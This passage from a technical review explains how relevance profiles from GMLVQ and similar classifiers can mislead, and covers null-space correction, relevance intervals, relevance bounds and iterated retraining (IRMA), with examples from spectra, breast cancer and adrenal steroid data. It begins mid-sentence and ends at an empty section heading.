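so that every training example maps to the same number under both. Write δ for the difference ω − ω′. The condition says that δᵀX = 0, which holds exactly when δᵀXXᵀδ = 0. Apart from a constant factor, δᵀXXᵀδ is the variance of the training data along δ. Two weight vectors are therefore equivalent when they differ only along directions in which the data do not vary. Those directions make up the null space of the data. In the example it contains the single direction (1, −1, 0), because x₁ − x₂ is zero for every input.

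If Ω has several rows, each can change along the null space independently of the others. For the classifier to stay the same, the prototypes must also keep their mapped positions, which they do if they vary only in directions in which the data vary.

A data set can have a null space even without duplicated features. After centring, n training examples can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with 30 examples and 256 features, at least 227 directions are null whatever the features measure. A constant feature, like the one that ranked highly in the mushroom data, also adds a null direction.

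GMLVQ training does not penalize weight in these directions. Its step changes Ω only along the gaps between an example and the two prototypes. If the prototypes start at the class averages and all features start with equal weight, neither gap ever has a component along a null direction n. The step then leaves Ωn unchanged, and only the rescaling can change that direction's share of the relevance. With 256 features and 30 examples, the null directions start with at least 89% of the total. The denominator of the GLVQ cost discourages weight on noise, but it does not discourage this weight, which adds nothing to any distance. If training starts from a random matrix instead, the null space can add random peaks to the profile.

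*Efficient Metric Learning for the Analysis of Motion Data* (Hosseini and Hammer, 2016) describes the same problem for large margin nearest neighbor (LMNN). LMNN learns the same kind of distance matrix as GMLVQ, but for a classifier that compares each input with its nearest training examples instead of with prototypes. Its training objective does not depend on the null-space part of the matrix. Hosseini and Hammer point out that this random part can matter for new data, which usually have a different null space.

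Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors whose readings were always identical during training, and the first sensor later reads one unit too high. The mapped value then shifts by 0.8, 0, 0.4 or 2.8, depending on which row of the table describes the classifier. The profile in the last row correctly shows that its classifier is very sensitive to a change in x₁ alone. But no training example contained such a change, so this sensitivity gives no information about the classes.

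### Projecting the null space out

Strickert and colleagues correct the ambiguity by choosing one representative from each set of equivalent mappings. Let v₁, …, v_I be the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with non-zero eigenvalues. The corrected weights are

ω* = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀω) vᵢ, summed over these eigenvectors only.

This removes the part of ω that lies in the null space. For ω = (0.8, 0, 0.6), the part along (1, −1, 0) is (0.4, −0.4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). All four rows of the table give this same result. Of all the equivalent vectors, it has the smallest sum of squared weights, and so the smallest L2 norm.

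Hosseini and Hammer note that, for ordinary feature vectors, principal component analysis can achieve the same effect before training by removing the directions without variance. Correcting the matrix after training also works for other kinds of data. For example, they compared recordings of human movement by aligning them in time, separately for each sensor component, and then learning a matrix over the resulting distances. They expected misleading peaks because neighbouring joints move together, and they report that the correction substantially affected the variance of the relevance profile.

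The correction can also improve predictions. Strickert and Seifert tested a forerunner of it on predicting the alcohol content of wine from infrared spectra, with 94 training samples, 30 test samples and 256 channels. The correlation between predicted and true values on the test samples rose from 0.990 to 0.995. The original weights jumped erratically from channel to channel, while the corrected ones formed coherent bands, as expected for a smooth spectrum. Correcting the weights from a second method also revealed similarities between the two solutions.

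The first set of weights came from the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a standard formula that gives the exact fit to the training data with the smallest sum of squared weights. The correction still reduced that sum from about 129,000 to about 1,000, which was possible only because it changed the mapping slightly. The training correlation fell from 1 to 0.999. Most of the erratic weight was therefore on directions in which the data vary very little. A correction that removes only the exact null space, where the data do not vary at all, would leave that weight in place.

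The corrected profile is unique, but it makes correlated features hard to find. If ten identical copies share the weight of 0.8, each has a weight of 0.08. After squaring and rescaling, each copy has a relevance of 0.015 and the third feature has 0.85. The copies' relevances add up to only 0.15, although their combined weight in the mapping is larger than the third feature's. A user who discards features with low relevance, as Canducci and colleagues suggest, would delete all ten copies and lose the stronger signal.

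Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning* that the correction preserves the peaks of strongly relevant features, but that weakly relevant features share their relevance and become indistinguishable from noise when there are many of them.

### From one profile to an interval for each feature

Frénay and colleagues proposed a way to compute a minimum and a maximum relevance for each feature under a given linear mapping, replacing the single relevance value. Schulz and colleagues extended this method to learned distances such as GMLVQ's.

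Some limit on the weights is necessary, because otherwise the maximum can be infinite. The first copy in the example could have a weight of a million if the second had a weight of −999,999.2. Schulz and colleagues allow only the equivalent vectors with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, or L1 norm. In the example that minimum is 1.4, and every vector (0.8 − b, b, 0.6) with b between 0 and 0.8 reaches it. The intervals are therefore

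- 0 to 0.8 for the first feature,
- 0 to 0.8 for the second,
- 0.6 to 0.6 for the third.

A lower limit above zero means the mapping requires the feature. A lower limit of zero with a high upper limit means other features can replace it, and a feature with both limits at zero contributes nothing to the mapping. So the third feature is necessary, while either copy can replace the other. The L2 norm could not show this because it has only one minimum, an even split between the copies.

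To compute the intervals, let n₁, n₂ and so on be the null directions and write every equivalent vector as ω′ = ω + Σᵢ αᵢnᵢ. First find τ, the smallest possible value of Σₖ |ω′ₖ|. Then, for each feature j, solve

minimize tⱼ, subject to Σₖ tₖ ≤ τ, with tₖ ≥ ω′ₖ and tₖ ≥ −ω′ₖ for every feature k.

The variables are the αᵢ and the tₖ, where each tₖ stands for the absolute value of a weight. Since the objective and the constraints are linear, standard linear programming software can solve the problem. Finding the maximum requires solving two problems, one for the largest positive value of ω′ⱼ and one for the most negative value. The larger of the two in magnitude is the upper limit. That makes three problems per feature for each row of Ω, or 768 for a row with 256 features.

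If Ω has several rows, Schulz and colleagues use its standard form, built from the eigenvectors of Λ, then find the intervals for each row and add them up. The interval limits are absolute rather than squared weights, so they are not directly comparable with the diagonal of Λ.

### How much change to allow

Features in measured data are rarely exact copies of each other, so a strict version of the method would find little ambiguity unless there were fewer examples than features. Schulz and colleagues relax the method in two ways.

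The first is to treat directions with little variance as if they had none. They call the number of remaining directions the effective dimension. Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.98, so their difference has a variance of 0.04. Changing their weights from (0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0.4) changes the mapped value by 0.4(x₁ − x₂), which has a standard deviation of 0.08. The two features' total contribution to the mapped value has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the two mappings are nearly identical.

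The choice of effective dimension affects every interval. Schulz and colleagues try many values. For each one, they compute the intervals and, for each limit, a mapping that attains it. They classify the training and test data with all these mappings, average the errors, and choose a value that combines a low test error with a large assumed null space. This is a sensible way to find out how much change the classifier tolerates, but the resulting test errors are no longer an independent measure of performance because the test data helped to choose the effective dimension.

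They also allow an L1 norm up to 1% above the minimum, because noise can tilt a null direction slightly. The equivalent weights might become, for instance, (0.8 − 0.99b, b, 0.6), so that moving all of the first feature's weight to the second raises the norm from 1.4 to 1.408. Without the tolerance, the first feature's interval would be 0.8 to 0.8 and the second's 0 to 0, which would make the first look indispensable and the second useless even though they are almost interchangeable. With the tolerance, both have an interval from 0 to about 0.81.

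### A test with a known answer

Schulz and colleagues first tried the intervals on artificial data in which they knew every feature's role. The points form four clusters at the corners of a square, and opposite corners belong to the same class (the XOR problem). Features 1, 2 and 3 are noisy copies of one coordinate, and feature 4 is the other coordinate. Features 5 and 6 are irrelevant and identical to each other.

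GMLVQ with two prototypes per class made no errors on the training or test data, using almost only one direction. One direction is enough because projecting the square onto its diagonal puts one class at the two ends and the other in the middle. Features 1, 2 and 3 all carry the same information, but they received different weights. Feature 4 had the most weight, features 1 and 3 had half as much, and feature 2 had as little as features 5 and 6. The differences among features 1, 2 and 3 therefore reflect the noise or the course of training, not their usefulness.

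The smallest effective dimension without test errors was 3. This fits the design of the data, which have three distinct sources of variation because two of the six features are copies of the first coordinate and one is a copy of the irrelevant feature. With this setting, feature 4 had a high lower limit. Features 1, 2 and 3 had lower limits near zero and upper limits about as high as feature 4's, while features 5 and 6 had upper limits of almost zero. The intervals therefore reflected the design of the data, which the classifier's original profile did not show.

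Schulz and colleagues also used three standard methods to reproduce the output of the same mapping, and none showed that any one of the three copies would suffice. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, gave the copies equal weights, as did the elastic net, which penalizes both squared and absolute weights. The lasso, which penalizes only absolute weights, ranked feature 1 highest, then feature 3, then feature 2, an order they attribute to the added noise.

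The method passed this check, and the experiments with penalties lacked this kind of check. But it was tested on only one small data set, with a strong signal and copies that the researchers made themselves.

### Spectra and steroids

Their other three data sets have no known answer. They trained GMLVQ on all three, with Ω limited to two rows, and LMNN on the last.

| Data and method | Features | Training examples | Training error | Test error | Effective dimension |
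|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, GMLVQ | 256 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Tecator, GMLVQ | 100 | 43 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Steroids, GMLVQ | 32 | 110 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 15 |
| Steroids, LMNN | 32 | 110 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 20 |

Schulz and colleagues used the same wine spectra as Strickert and Seifert, but divided alcohol content into three classes. To make the problem harder, they swapped the usual training and test sets, which left only 30 spectra for training. After the correction, training error stayed at zero and test error fell from 0.29 to 0.14, or from about 27 misclassified spectra to about 13. The effective dimension came from the same test data, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. The size of the drop is still good evidence that much of the original weight reflected chance patterns in the 30 training spectra.

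Every channel in the wine data had a lower limit of zero, so no single channel was necessary for the mapping. The upper limits were high for a few channels and low for many. When Schulz and colleagues averaged all the mappings that attained the limits, the resulting profile was extremely sparse and the test error was again 0.14. A user can conclude that a few channels are enough to reproduce the classifier, with some choice about which ones.

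Tecator is a set of 215 meat samples, each with light absorbance measured at 100 wavelengths and classed into one of three fat levels. Schulz and colleagues swapped the training and test sets here too. GMLVQ kept two directions this time, so they added the intervals for the two rows. Again, very few wavelengths were indispensable, and a few could account for most of the mapping.

The steroid data, from a clinical study of adrenal tumours, describe 147 patients by 32 markers. On a test set of 37 patients, GMLVQ made one mistake and LMNN made two, so they were about equally accurate. Their intervals agreed on a few markers, such as number 19, but often emphasized different ones. Some of this disagreement may come from the different effective dimensions, since a larger assumed null space allows more substitutions. But the two methods may also have learned different mappings that work about equally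 well, which no interval computed from one mapping would show.

The training set has 110 patients and only 32 markers, so a shortage of examples does not create a null space. Most of the ambiguity in the steroid intervals probably comes from directions with small but real variance, which Schulz and colleagues chose to ignore. These directions could still matter medically, because a small difference between two hormone levels could distinguish the tumours. Classification error can show whether ignoring them loses useful information, but only roughly, because the test set has just 37 patients.

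### When two features replace one

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't match the strict definitions of strong and weak relevance. If two features together carry the same information as a third, minimizing the L1 norm favors the single feature because it needs less total weight.

Suppose an exam has two papers with independent marks, and the features are the total mark and the mark on each paper, all standardized. The total is 0.71 times the sum of the two paper marks. A mapping that uses only the total has weights (1, 0, 0). The weights (0, 0.71, 0.71) give the same result, but their absolute values sum to 1.41 instead of 1, so the method excludes them. The total mark therefore gets the interval [1, 1], and each paper gets [0, 0].

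By the definitions, all three marks are weakly relevant, since any two determine the third. But the intervals make the total look indispensable and the papers irrelevant. With a 1% tolerance, the total's lower limit falls only to about 0.98 and the papers' upper limits rise only to about 0.02. The low upper limits in the wine data therefore do not prove that those channels contain no information about alcohol. Several of them together might replace one of the peaks at a slightly higher total weight.

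### Other mappings

The intervals also take the mapping as given. Schulz and colleagues define equivalence by whether the mapped data stay the same, regardless of accuracy. If training left some weight on a noise feature, its lower limit can be above zero because the mapping cannot be reproduced without it, even though the classifier might work better if the feature were removed.

The opposite error is more serious for someone looking for disease markers. Suppose two measurements each separate the classes perfectly but vary independently within each class, and training happened to use only the first. The data vary in both directions, so there is no null space, and the weights (1, 0) have no equivalent. The interval is 1 to 1 for the first measurement and 0 to 0 for the second. The first measurement is therefore indispensable for this mapping but not for the diagnosis, because a classifier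 that used only the second would also make no errors.

Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, make the same criticism, that the method of Schulz and colleagues interprets "a specific given model only". They instead train a linear support vector machine with an L1 penalty, then search for the smallest and largest weight of each feature among all linear classifiers whose training loss is no higher and whose L1 norm is at most slightly higher. The mapped points may change as long as the classes remain equally well separated. In the example with two perfect measurements, both would now have a lower limit of zero if they need about the same weight.

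On the breast cancer data with 30 features, this search found that every feature was relevant and none was indispensable. Göpfert and colleagues confirmed that none was indispensable by retraining without each feature in turn, which never lowered performance. The result is plausible because the features describe only ten properties of cell nuclei, each recorded as a mean, a standard error and a worst value. When they kept only the ten worst values, the one for texture became indispensable. Removing a feature's substitutes can thus make it indispensable, so a user who deletes features should recompute the intervals after each deletion.

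The intervals remain unstable even with a wider search. Göpfert and colleagues also analysed the steroid data, using 64 splits into training and test patients. For most markers, the upper limits varied about as much between splits as the weights of the original support vector machine. They take this as reassurance that the method adds little instability of its own, but it also means that the method does not remove the instability of the original classifier.

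Their search covers linear classifiers with a single weight vector and does not apply directly to GMLVQ, whose matrix can have several directions and whose prototypes move as the distance changes. Lövdal and Biehl look for other good GMLVQ classifiers by removing the direction the first classifier used and training again.

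## Retraining after the dominant direction is removed

Iterated relevance matrix analysis (IRMA) removes the direction a GMLVQ classifier relied on and measures how well a new classifier does without it, to check whether the first one left useful information unused. Lövdal and Biehl introduced the method in the 2023 conference paper *Improved Interpretation of Feature Relevances* and extended it in a 2024 article. Other researchers had already applied the same idea to support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis, mainly to reduce the number of dimensions. Lövdal and Biehl use it to interpret relevance profiles, and a later brain-scan study, *IRMA*, uses it to remove differences between hospitals.

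### The algorithm

The first step is ordinary GMLVQ training on standardized features. Lövdal and Biehl call this iteration 0, so iteration 1 is the first retraining. Let v₀ be the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, scaled to length 1. The second classifier trains in the usual way, except that after every update the algorithm replaces Ω with

Ω(I − v₀v₀ᵀ)

and then rescales it so that the diagonal of Λ sums to 1. This makes Ωv₀ zero, so the new classifier cannot distinguish two inputs that differ only along v₀. Its own leading eigenvector, v₁, is at right angles to v₀. Iteration 2 removes both directions by multiplying Ω by I − v₀v₀ᵀ − v₁v₁ᵀ, and so on. After each iteration the user measures balanced accuracy on held-out data, and stops when it comes close to chance, which is 0.5 for two classes.

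The projection has to follow every training step, because each step would usually put some weight back on v₀. Projecting this way has the same effect as deleting the component along v₀ from all data points and prototypes before retraining.

The algorithm removes a direction but leaves the features themselves available. With two features and v₀ = (0.6, 0.8), the new classifier cannot use 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, but it can still use 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. A feature can therefore score high in more than one iteration.

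When v₀ has nearly all the weight in the first matrix, the second eigenvector is arbitrary, so IRMA removes v₀ and trains a new classifier on the directions that the first one did not use. Training then favors the best separation possible without v₀, and the new classifier's accuracy measures how good that separation is.

### A test with two informative features

Lövdal and Biehl first tried IRMA on the four-feature artificial data mentioned earlier, with 300 points for training and 300 for testing. The class means are 16 units apart on the second feature, where each class has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so this feature alone nearly separates the classes. On the first feature, the means are 2 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the classes overlap heavily. The other two features are noise.

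| Iteration | Leading direction | Balanced accuracy, training | Balanced accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.18, 0.98, −0.02, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | (0.98, −0.18, −0.02, −0.02) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | nothing useful left | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Retraining gave the right result. Iteration 0 relied on the second feature and iteration 1 on the first, after which no information about the classes remained. The profile from iteration 0 alone gives the first feature a relevance of 0.03, but that feature is strongly relevant by the strict definition, because adding it to the second raises the best possible accuracy from about 99.0% to 99.2%.

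The accuracy of 0.68 understates how well the first feature separates the classes. With these distributions, a classifier that used only the first feature would be right 76% of the time. Iteration 1 could not produce that classifier because it was limited to the direction at right angles to v₀. Since v₀ contained a little of the first feature, that direction has a weight of −0.18 on the second. The class with higher values on the first feature also has higher values on the second, so the negative weight brings the classes closer together. The expected accuracy along (0.98, −0.18) is about 69%, which agrees well with the measurements. A user who took the −0.18 as evidence about the second feature would get its relation to the classes backwards.

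### When a second direction works

High accuracy in iteration 1 proves that there is class information outside v₀. It does not prove that this information is new.

IRMA's outcome can depend on the ambiguity within a single mapping, for example when two features are exact copies of each other. If v₀ = (1, 0), the first classifier uses only the first copy, and iteration 1 can switch to the second with no loss of accuracy. If v₀ = (1, 1)/√2, the mapped training data are the same apart from their scale, but they do not vary along the only remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, so iteration 1 can do no better than chance. Removing the null space of the data first would always give the second outcome, but nothing would be lost because both copies would already appear in the first profile.

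Even without copies, later directions may only be substitutes for the first. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, the log-odds of one class over the other are a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. No further direction can improve a classifier that has found those weights. The artificial data are close to this case. Their ideal direction, for standardized features, is about (0.15, 0.99), and iteration 0 found (0.18, 0.98). The direction from iteration 1 is informative on its own but adds almost nothing to the direction from iteration 0.

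This also explains Lövdal and Biehl's remark that, for two classes, training an LVQ classifier on the projections onto v₀, v₁ and the later directions will recover the original classifier, because v₀ separates the classes best.

### Breast cancer cells

The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 569 tissue samples, 357 benign and 212 malignant, each described by 30 features of its cell nuclei. Lövdal and Biehl estimated accuracy from 30 random splits into training and test halves, and took the relevance profiles from one run on all the data.

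Iterations 0 and 1 had virtually the same balanced accuracy but very different relevance profiles. In both, the leading eigenvalue was about 1.0, so the second classifier could not have reused a minor direction of the first. Features 4 and 14 appear irrelevant in iteration 0 but are the most important in iteration 1, each with a relevance above 0.1, more than three times an equal share. Feature 21 dominates iteration 2 but has little relevance in most of the others.

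Accuracy then fell slowly: it was still about 0.84 in iteration 4, then 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70, and 0.56 by iteration 14. A biologist who ruled out features 4 and 14 from the first profile alone would have discarded measurements that support an equally good diagnosis.

But IRMA may have found several features related to the size of the nuclei rather than a second sign of cancer. If Lövdal and Biehl number the features in the data set's usual order, as Göpfert and colleagues do, feature 4 is the mean area of the nuclei, feature 14 is the standard error of the area, and feature 21 is the "worst" value of the radius. The data set also records perimeter, which is another measure of size.

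The 2023 paper provides a rough check on whether the results are stable. In it, Lövdal and Biehl trained on a quarter of the samples, estimated accuracy from five splits, and took the profiles from a single split. Accuracy again barely changed at first, from 0.96 to 0.95, but then fell faster, to 0.86, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.57. Features 25 and 26 were now the ones that appeared irrelevant in iteration 0 but mattered in iteration 1. Both papers also list the features whose relevance stayed below 0.02 throughout the first four iterations: 9 and 18 in the earlier paper, and 9, 12, 13, 18 and 19 in the later one.

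Both studies found a second, equally good direction, but its features differed between them. The two studies used different amounts of training data, which probably explains part of the difference. Instability in one iteration also carries over to later ones, because each iteration depends on what the earlier ones removed. If two runs differ in iteration 0, a feature that ranks highest in the first profile of one run may not appear until the second profile of the other. The set of features found over several iterations could therefore be more stable than any single profile, but neither paper tests this.

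### Seven kinds of image region

With several classes, the user also has to decide how many directions to remove at a time. If the aim is to compare relevance profiles, Lövdal and Biehl recommend removing enough directions to cover nearly all of the eigenvalue sum, because the classifiers then work in separate subspaces. Removing one direction at a time lets successive classifiers share information, which may improve their accuracy but makes their profiles harder to interpret.

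They tested the multi-class version on the image-region data from the first GMLVQ experiments, this time with 18 features, having dropped a 19th that had the same value for every region. Each iteration removed three directions.

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The accuracy of 0.52 in iteration 3 is far above chance, which is about 0.14 with seven classes. Accuracy reached chance only when almost no dimensions were left to train on, since six iterations use up all 18. Lövdal and Biehl judge that the first two iterations contain most of the class information. As with the cancer data, a feature that appears irrelevant in iteration 0 is by far the most important in iteration 1 (here, feature 6). Features 1 and 3 have relevances of at most 0.02 in each of the first four iterations.

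The 0.81 result is weaker evidence of overlooked information than the corresponding result on the cancer data. Lövdal and Biehl acknowledge that iteration 1 could reuse directions the first classifier had relied on to some extent, because the three directions removed after iteration 0 covered only 89% of the eigenvalue sum. Removing five would have covered practically all of it, but they removed three for illustration.

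### Classifying in the combined subspace

If the later directions contain information that the first classifier missed, combining them should improve accuracy. Lövdal and Biehl tested this with plain GLVQ, which does not learn a distance, because GMLVQ would most likely return to the solution of iteration 0. They trained GLVQ separately on all the features, on the main eigenvectors of one GMLVQ matrix (enough to cover 99% of the eigenvalue sum), and on the directions collected by IRMA, one from each iteration. The table gives average balanced accuracy over 30 splits.

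| Data | Prototypes per class | All features | GMLVQ directions | IRMA directions | Number of IRMA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1 | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 2 |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 2 |
| Image regions | 1 | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 7 |
| Image regions | 2 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 7 |
| Image regions | 3 | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.898 | 6 |

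Both kinds of reduced space do clearly better than the full set of features on the cancer data and somewhat better on the image regions. The difference between the two kinds of space is tiny. IRMA's largest gain over GMLVQ is 0.010, where the standard deviations between splits are 0.01 and 0.02, and IRMA does worse in one of the six rows. The first row doesn't test IRMA, because its single direction is the leading eigenvector from ordinary GMLVQ training. IRMA may also have had a slight advantage, since Lövdal and Biehl tried subspaces of increasing size and appear to list the best one.

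With three prototypes per class, GMLVQ scored 0.963 on the cancer data and 0.911 on the image regions. The combined subspace scored 0.002 higher on the first and 0.013 lower on the second. Lövdal and Biehl call the gains marginal and suggest that these problems may be too easy to leave much room for improvement. Redundancy between the directions would also explain the result. If the classes were normally distributed and the errors independent, two directions that each gave 96% accuracy would give over 99% when optimally combined.

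### Every near-optimal linear classifier

IRMA produces a short sequence of good classifiers, whereas relevance bounds cover a whole set of them. *Feature Relevance Bounds for Linear Classification* (Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and Hammer, 2017) proposed the bounds, and a longer paper added formal definitions and further tests.

The method starts from a baseline classifier, which assigns the classes +1 and −1 by the sign of wᵀx − b. (Here w is a list of feature weights, not a prototype.) A linear support vector machine with an L1 penalty finds it:

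minimize Σⱼ |wⱼ| + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, ξᵢ is the amount by which the example falls short of the required margin, and C sets the cost of such shortfalls. Let M be the baseline's sum of absolute weights and L its total shortfall. For each feature j, the method then finds the smallest and largest |wⱼ| under the same margin constraints and two further limits:

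Σⱼ |wⱼ| ≤ (1 + δ)M and Σᵢ ξᵢ ≤ L.

The number δ sets how much extra weight is allowed. As with the intervals for a fixed mapping, computing the limits takes three linear programs per feature, or 90 for the breast cancer data. A lower limit above zero now means that every classifier in the set uses the feature.

Göpfert and colleagues justify the two limits with a standard upper bound on the error for new data, which grows only slightly when δ is small. "Near-optimal" therefore refers to this bound, and a classifier outside the set may predict just as well. For example, suppose one class has points at (1, 2) and (2, 1), the other has points at (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and C is large. Either feature alone separates the classes perfectly but needs a weight of 1. The baseline uses both, with weights of ⅓ each, for a total of ⅔. With δ = 0.1, the lower limit for each feature is 0.27, so both look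 indispensable. The limits reach zero only at δ = 0.5. Two independent measurements that each separate the classes perfectly thus get lower limits of zero only if combining them barely reduces the total weight.

Göpfert and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial data in which the informative features were known and some of them were duplicates. The task was to list every informative feature, including the replaceable ones. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of listed features that are informative, with recall, the share of informative features that are listed. A perfect list has an F1 score of 1.

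| Method | 3 informative features of 14, 512 examples | 12 informative features of 18, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance bounds | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Boruta | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Lasso | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Elastic net | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Ridge | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Boruta uses random forests to look for all relevant features, and the last three use the weight penalties described earlier. The bounds did best in both settings, with results averaged over ten random data sets in each. But the comparison with ridge is hardly informative, because Göpfert and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if its weight exceeded 0.00001, and ridge seldom shrinks weights that far. Ridge's precision, 0.21 in one setting and 0.67 in the other, equals the share of informative features in the data, so it apparently marked every feature as relevant.

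The cutoff matters for the bounds too, because a δ above zero usually leaves room to give even a noise feature a small weight. *Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression* (2019), which extends the method to ordered classes such as disease stages, sets the cutoff from the data. It shuffles a feature's values among the examples, which keeps their distribution but breaks any link to the class, and recomputes the upper limit. A real feature counts as relevant only if its upper limit exceeds those of nearly all the shuffled ones. *FRI* (2019) turns the bounds into a tool for exploring data interactively.

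In the breast cancer data, every feature was relevant but replaceable according to the bounds. The classifier's F1 score for diagnosis was 0.9589 with all the features, 0.9577 with only the ten mean values, 0.9429 with only the ten worst values, and 0.8889 with only the ten standard errors. A third of the features is therefore enough for almost the same result, and more than one such subset is a reasonable choice. When only the standard errors were available, feature 14 became indispensable. It is one of the two features that appeared irrelevant in IRMA's iteration 0 and led the ranking in iteration 1.

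The two methods disagree about features 9, 12, 13, 18 and 19, which Lövdal and Biehl say could be considered irrelevant. Their criterion covers only the first four iterations, and the fifth still reached an accuracy of 0.84, possibly with the help of some of these features. A biologist looking for every marker therefore can't rely on IRMA's list of irrelevant features, which may include relevant ones. The bounds don't help narrow the search either, because they treat a feature as relevant if any classifier in the set gives it even a very small weight, and they rule out no features.

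### Incomplete does not mean unfaithful

Retraining shows that the first relevance profile does not include all the informative features. The profile can still be accurate about its own classifier, because iteration 1 produces a different classifier with its own matrix and, as Lövdal and Biehl point out, prototypes in entirely different positions. How well the retrained classifier works depends on the data and does not affect what the first classifier computes.

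Göpfert and colleagues distinguish relevance to one classifier from relevance to a set of classifiers. A feature is relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with a random draw from that feature's distribution sometimes changes the decision. It is strongly relevant to a set of classifiers if it is relevant to all of them, and weakly relevant if it is relevant to some but not all. Feature 14 can therefore be irrelevant to one good classifier and essential to another.

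The algebra also supports the first profile, because Λ had nearly a single direction here, and in that case the profile ranks the features correctly. To test whether a profile is faithful, a user would have to change the feature's values and count how many of the first classifier's decisions change. Training a second classifier cannot replace this test and would not reveal an unfaithful profile, such as the earlier one that gave half the relevance to a feature with no effect on any decision.

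### When to stop, and how to combine the profiles

Lövdal and Biehl leave a formal stopping rule to future work. Stopping when accuracy fell to chance worked on the artificial data, where accuracy dropped from 0.68 to 0.51 in one step. On the cancer data, accuracy declined gradually, and they used their judgment to keep four directions. The stopping point affects the conclusions, because a feature that appears only in iteration 5 counts as irrelevant if the user stops earlier.

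Another problem is how to merge the relevance profiles from the iterations into one. Lövdal and Biehl consider this difficult because the iterations differ in accuracy. In the artificial example, the two informative features have relevances of about 0.03 and 0.96 in iteration 0, and the reverse in iteration 1. A plain average gives them about 0.50 each, which hides that the second feature is far more useful. Weighting each iteration by its test accuracy above chance gives about 0.28 and 0.71. This looks more sensible, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer it to other weightings.

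The two choices also depend on each other. If every iteration keeps one direction and the user continues until none is left, the directions v₀, v₁ and so on form an orthonormal basis. Each feature's squared entries then sum to 1 across the basis, so an unweighted total would give every feature the same relevance, including pure noise.

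## Relevance profiles in medicine and biology

Researchers can check a relevance profile directly on artificial data because they know which features are informative. Nobody knows this for patients or proteins, so in applications people judge a profile indirectly, by asking whether its top features make biological sense, whether the classifier works on new cases, or whether the profile exposes a flaw in the data. In the best-known medical use of GMLVQ, a urine steroid test for adrenal cancer, the top features make good biological sense and the classifier has worked very well on new patients, but its ranking of the steroids is still mostly untested.

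### A urine test for adrenal cancer

The adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, produce steroid hormones. About one in twenty CT or MRI scans happens to reveal a lump in one of them. Most of these lumps are harmless adenomas, but 2% to 12% are adrenocortical carcinomas, which surgery can cure only at an early stage. Scans detect nearly all the carcinomas, but many adenomas also look suspicious on them, so some patients have unnecessary operations.

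Taylor, Biehl and colleagues (2009), in *Development of urinary steroid profiling as a high-throughput screening tool*, gave an early account of using steroids in urine to distinguish malignant adrenal tumors (carcinomas) from benign ones (adenomas). The patient collects urine for 24 hours, a laboratory measures 32 steroids in it, and a classifier compares the results with the profiles of a typical carcinoma and a typical adenoma. The approach relies on a change in carcinoma cells. *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* explains that these cells lose some of their specialization and no longer complete hormone production, so unfinished precursors accumulate.

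Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011) published the full results, from 45 carcinoma patients and 102 adenoma patients, in *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*. Using all 32 steroids, GMLVQ detected 90% of carcinomas (sensitivity) and correctly identified 90% of adenomas (specificity). The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen carcinoma patient scores higher than a randomly chosen adenoma patient.

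Arlt and colleagues then used the relevances to choose a shorter panel of the nine steroids that distinguished the tumours best. Sensitivity and specificity fell only to 88%, with an AUC of 0.96. This drop corresponds to about one more misclassified carcinoma and two more misclassified adenomas.

So nine steroids are enough, which is useful to a laboratory, but the result is weaker evidence that these are the right nine. There are about 28 million ways to choose nine steroids out of 32, and many are neighbours on the same production pathway, so other panels may do just as well. In the interval analysis of the steroid data described earlier, two about equally accurate methods often emphasized different markers, which is a reason to expect this.

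The top-ranked marker, tetrahydro-11-deoxycortisol (THS), has better support than the list as a whole. The body makes THS from 11-deoxycortisol, a precursor of cortisol. *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* cites several studies in which THS was the most informative steroid, though all were small and retrospective. According to *Review of Diagnostic Modalities for Adrenal Incidentaloma*, Arlt and colleagues also found raised urinary levels of male hormone precursors in 71% of carcinoma patients and 2% of adenoma patients. That comparison does not depend on the classifier, so it is separate evidence that these precursors help distinguish the tumours.

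A relevance profile cannot show whether THS is a cause or a consequence of the cancer, because either can distinguish patients equally well. The usual explanation is that the tumour produces the excess THS, in which case lowering it would not treat the tumour. A shortage or fault of the converting enzyme would explain the excess, but *Future Directions* describes the mechanism as unclear.

*How to Differentiate* also notes that the 2011 study included patients whose cancer had already spread, and their diagnosis is seldom in doubt. Including them could affect the ranking as well as the accuracy. A steroid that rises only in advanced disease would score well in such a sample but be of little use for finding small tumours.

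### The prospective study

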